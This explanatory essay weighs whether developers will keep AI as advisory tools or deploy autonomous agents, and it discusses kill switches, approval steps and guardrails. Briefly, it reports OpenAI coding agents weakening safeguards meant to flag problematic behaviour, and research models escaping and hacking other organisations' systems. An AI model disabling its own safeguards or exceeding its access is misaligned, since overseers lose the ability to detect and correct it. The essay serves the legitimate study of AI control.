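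Stopping an agent is a separate problem from limiting its access. OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Although fast for a person, that may be slow for software, since Knight Capital's router would have made more than 50,000 trades in 35 seconds. Agents therefore still need barriers that work before anyone notices a problem.

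The agent must also be unable to weaken its own limits. OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. A coding agent is unusually well placed to do this because safeguards are software, which it is built to change. OpenAI designed Control Room so that its most capable research models stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable, which means an agent running on one of those models would stop itself by disabling it.

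## The argument over whether AI developers will prefer tools to agents

OpenAI built barriers around agents that still plan their own work. A developer could instead build AI that only answers questions and suggests plans, and leave every action to a person. People who expect most developers to prefer something like this can draw on the history of games, factories, trading and medicine. Their argument has four steps:

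1. Builders who could have used goal-directed systems often chose more constrained ones.
2. They had commercial and practical reasons, such as reliability, cost and control, and weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe.
3. Those reasons will still apply when AI is much more capable.
4. Most advanced AI will therefore be constrained.

No single author makes the whole argument, but several have defended or attacked parts of it, starting long before anyone sold language-model agents.

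### Software as a tool

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a safe and very powerful AI agent. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and offered as a counterexample Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore, and the driver can also change the settings. A reader reposted this criticism as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

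As Karnofsky defines them, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution.

*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, while a person reading a tool's list would presumably reject it. This protection depends on the person understanding the list. A summary might leave out a drawback that people would care about, or present a plan in the most attractive light.

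Karnofsky thought we should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all software so far could run as a tool and usually did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of that software never had a serious rival that acted by itself. Spreadsheet makers, for example, didn't have the option of building an agent that could do the accounts. Quick Medical Reference and Agent Script are better evidence, because their builders already had a more autonomous version and chose a less autonomous one. But makers of insulin pumps and coding agents moved toward more autonomy, and even route planning is now also part of an agent, the driverless car, which picks a route and then drives it. The record therefore supports saying "often" in the first step of the argument, but not "usually".

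### What customers pay for

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a commercial reason to expect developers to prefer tools. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. A customer may want a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for, and no single service needs every ability. A developer who builds services from separate components can test each component, reuse the good ones and have one system check another's proposals for flaws. Combining everything in one agent with its own broad goals would lose much of this, so Drexler found the practical incentives to build such an agent "surprisingly weak".

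Drexler argued against agents that improve themselves and pursue open-ended goals. The services he proposed could include agents with bounded tasks, so a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops fits his proposal. Language models have weakened another part of his case. Drexler thought a general agent would require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas broad ability could come from combining specialised systems. Now a single model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Companies still narrow it for each job with instructions and a choice of tools, but they no longer have to assemble general ability from parts.

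In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions a common reason for thinking that advanced AI could cause human extinction, which is that companies will profit from making it goal-directed. Grace treats goal-directedness as a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a system that would seize any opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees, such as buying research or building a mining empire, is near the other. What Grace calls weak pseudo-agents fall between them. They tend to bring about a result in familiar conditions but don't search for strange new ways to do it. An example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules.

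Grace doubts that the most goal-directed systems will be the most profitable. If an extreme optimiser would do terrible things because its goal was slightly wrong, then a milder version would do slightly wrong things, and customers would notice. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Buyers also can't verify what an agent will do, so they may choose one only if it is clearly better than a person with good tools.

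Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work had answered Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the argument for risk avoided them.

Some customers want solutions that nobody has thought of, and rules can cover only what somebody foresaw. A company looking for a new drug wants a molecule its chemists wouldn't have thought of, and AlphaGo was valuable partly because it found moves that experts wouldn't have played. A developer can get some of this benefit from an agent with only short-term goals. For example, a person might choose the agent's task every morning and let it plan only until the evening. The person and the agent would then pursue a long-term goal together, though the agent alone would not. But if the agent became much better than the person at choosing the next day's task, the person would have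 a reason to hand over that decision too.

### The price of asking a person

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will keep pushing developers towards agents. People who buy shares to hold for a few microseconds want profit rather than excellent advice, and they may lose that profit while waiting for a person to act on the advice.

This cost grows as AI improves. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

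$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

Suppose an AI spends nine minutes writing a report and a person spends one minute approving it. Removing the person would make the job about 11% faster. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, it writes the report in 5.4 seconds, but the person still needs a minute. Removing the person would then make the job about 12 times faster.

The person may also stop adding anything. In Branwen's account of chess contests where people could consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than they improved them, and may have been in a similar position.

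Drexler accepts this for fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not for strategic ones. Suppose an AI lists possible sites for a factory that will take three years to build, and the company's board spends a week choosing one. Leaving out the board would save less than 1% of the time. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options, so Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority.

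Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to stop acting. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only give advice. It will therefore do equally well when acting doesn't help and better when it does.

That condition matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a correct refund is worth $8 to a shop if its agent pays immediately and $5 if an employee approves it first, because approval takes time. Paying the wrong person costs the shop $60, and the employee catches every mistake. If *b* is the value of acting immediately, *a* the value with approval and *L* the loss from a mistake, then the shop should drop the approval step only when the agent's error rate *e* is low enough:

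$$e < \frac{b-a}{b+L}$$

Here the agent should ask before paying if its error rate is above 3/68, or about 4.4%. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time but estimates its error rate at 1% will pay immediately, and each refund will be worth $1.20 on average instead of the $5 it would have been worth if the agent had asked. The extra freedom helps only if the agent can judge its own reliability.

The formula also helps address the concern that earlier builders held back only because their systems were weak. INTERNIST-1 missed too many diagnoses, and Salesforce's agents skipped instructions. Once error rates fall below the limit, reasons like these no longer apply, and builders who cited them may well choose differently. Greater capability would not necessarily have solved Bethesda's problem in *Oblivion*, since more capable addicts would presumably have killed the skooma dealer more reliably.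 But a character capable enough to understand the quest could have left the dealer alone, so this reason might not last either.

Greater capability can also create new reasons for restraint, because a more capable agent can do more damage. If a mistake costs $60,000 instead of $60, the acceptable error rate falls to about one in 20,000. OpenAI cut its research models off from the live internet after they became good enough at hacking to enter other organisations' systems. Whether developers keep approval steps therefore depends on whether agents' error rates fall faster than the acceptable rate. Branwen grants that laws and fears of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

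### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen's second claim is that choosing actions makes an AI more intelligent as well as more useful. Before Karnofsky's critique, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had made the related argument that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think and what to find out. Karnofsky found this argument vague. Yudkowsky later answered the critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called Karnofsky's tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

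The actions Branwen discusses include choices made inside a computer, such as which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a hard problem and which examples to train on. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a chemical spoils. If it gets results from random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to find the answer to within a tenth of a degree. If it can choose the temperatures, it tests 50 degrees first, then 25 or 75, and halves the range each time. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when the temperatures are random, but only to log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

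AlphaGo is Branwen's best-known example. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game contained.

These examples are good evidence that developers will let AI make choices during training, but much weaker evidence that they will let the finished product act without approval. AlphaGo's practice games affected nobody, and a company can train a model by trial and error, freeze it and sell it as an adviser. Drexler relies on a similar separation when he argues that basic AI research needs little human intervention because its results don't directly affect the world. But OpenAI's escapes happened during research, so the separation has to be enforced.

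Some knowledge can come only from acting in the world. An AI that designs drugs, for example, eventually needs somebody to test them. Karnofsky answered that a tool could show people which data it lacked and how to collect them. People could then drop particular review steps once those steps clearly worked as intended. This is sensible engineering, but each added permission can also bring a tool closer to being an agent. Users of Claude Code similarly turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience.

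### Proposals to hold back by choice

If commercial pressures reliably favoured tools, nobody would need to campaign for them. Two papers from February 2025 ask developers to limit agents deliberately.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the system to choose experiments, and developers could use it to study how to build more intelligent AI safely.

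Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people.

A predictor's forecasts can have unintended effects on the world. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, some supporters may stay home and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have Scientist AI make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of what happens after it answers. That objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so they expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate. The strict guarantee holds only as computing power increases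 without limit, and a real system would have to approximate it.

A guardrail also has to be accurate enough for companies to leave it on. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which ten are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless actions to stop those ten. Companies could check only irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data. If all ten harmful actions were among them, false alarms would fall to about 80.

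In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face, would allow many agents but rule out the most autonomous kind. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches. At the third, it picks tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

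Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers decide which code the agent can use, so they can block some dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

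Supporters of full autonomy reply that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous, and that it could bring large economic gains and help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too, and they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy.

That judgment depends heavily on the definition. Coding agents write and run new code every day, which puts them at the top level of the scale, and their users clearly benefit. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that works on an isolated copy of a program, with no access to customers' data, wouldn't meet that definition. The proposal is easier to defend under this narrower definition, which mainly concerns what an agent may access and change rather than who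 chooses its steps.

### When tools add up to an agent

Even if every product is a tool, the products may not stay separate. Suppose one program recommends prices for a shop, a second posts those prices, and a third reports the resulting sales back to the first. Each has a narrow job, but together they form a closed loop that adjusts prices to increase sales, even though nobody decided to build a pricing agent. Drexler warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and says there is no bright line between agents and non-agents.

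People can also turn a tool into an agent on purpose. Bengio and colleagues explain that somebody could do this with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, and feeding back the results. They would rely on security, law and further guardrails to prevent this. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from executing has the same weakness, because if programmers can easily leave out the instruction to carry out an action, somebody else can easily add it.

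Having people approve each action may not control the overall result either, as Google Maps can illustrate. Suppose 4,000 drivers commute by two routes. Each route has a bridge, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers using it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a navigation app finds a quick link that lets drivers cross both bridges and avoid both wide roads. A bridge takes at most 40 minutes, so the app recommends the link to everyone, and everyone now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Any driver who returned to an old route would take 85 minutes. The app gave each driver the best available advice, and each driver freely approved it, but everyone's commute became 15 minutes longer.

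### The least cautious developer

Suppose that most developers do prefer constrained AI. One that doesn't may still be enough to cause serious harm. If 20 developers could each build a dangerous agent, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Some developers will also have weaker reasons for caution because other people will bear the losses from their mistakes. If the shop in the refund example bore only $6 of each $60 loss, it would drop the approval step once the error rate fell to 21%, instead of waiting for 4.4%. Grace makes this point more generally and expects the market to produce more agency than is best for society. Drexler sees little practical need for a general agent but thinks people will probably build one "unless actively prevented", because so many dream of doing so. Drexler is particularly worried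 about agents that simply try to make as much money as possible.

The danger from one reckless developer depends on how far its agent would outperform everyone else. Grace points out that people's tools keep improving. An agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 using AI. Drexler expects that defenders could use powerful AI services to find and contain a dangerous agent. Both arguments are weaker where speed decides the outcome, and Grace accepts that agents may have a substantial advantage in rapidly changing situations. A defender who needs a person to approve each response to a fast cyberattack may lose before the first approval, so even cautious organisations have a reason to use agents for defence.

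Karnofsky considered the possibility that somebody would release an agent to gain power before rival teams could. He thought a programmer that reckless would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so he favoured security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Bengio and colleagues think competition between companies and countries is already selecting for more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can stop this. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if something like Scientist AI can provide many of the benefits of autonomous AI.
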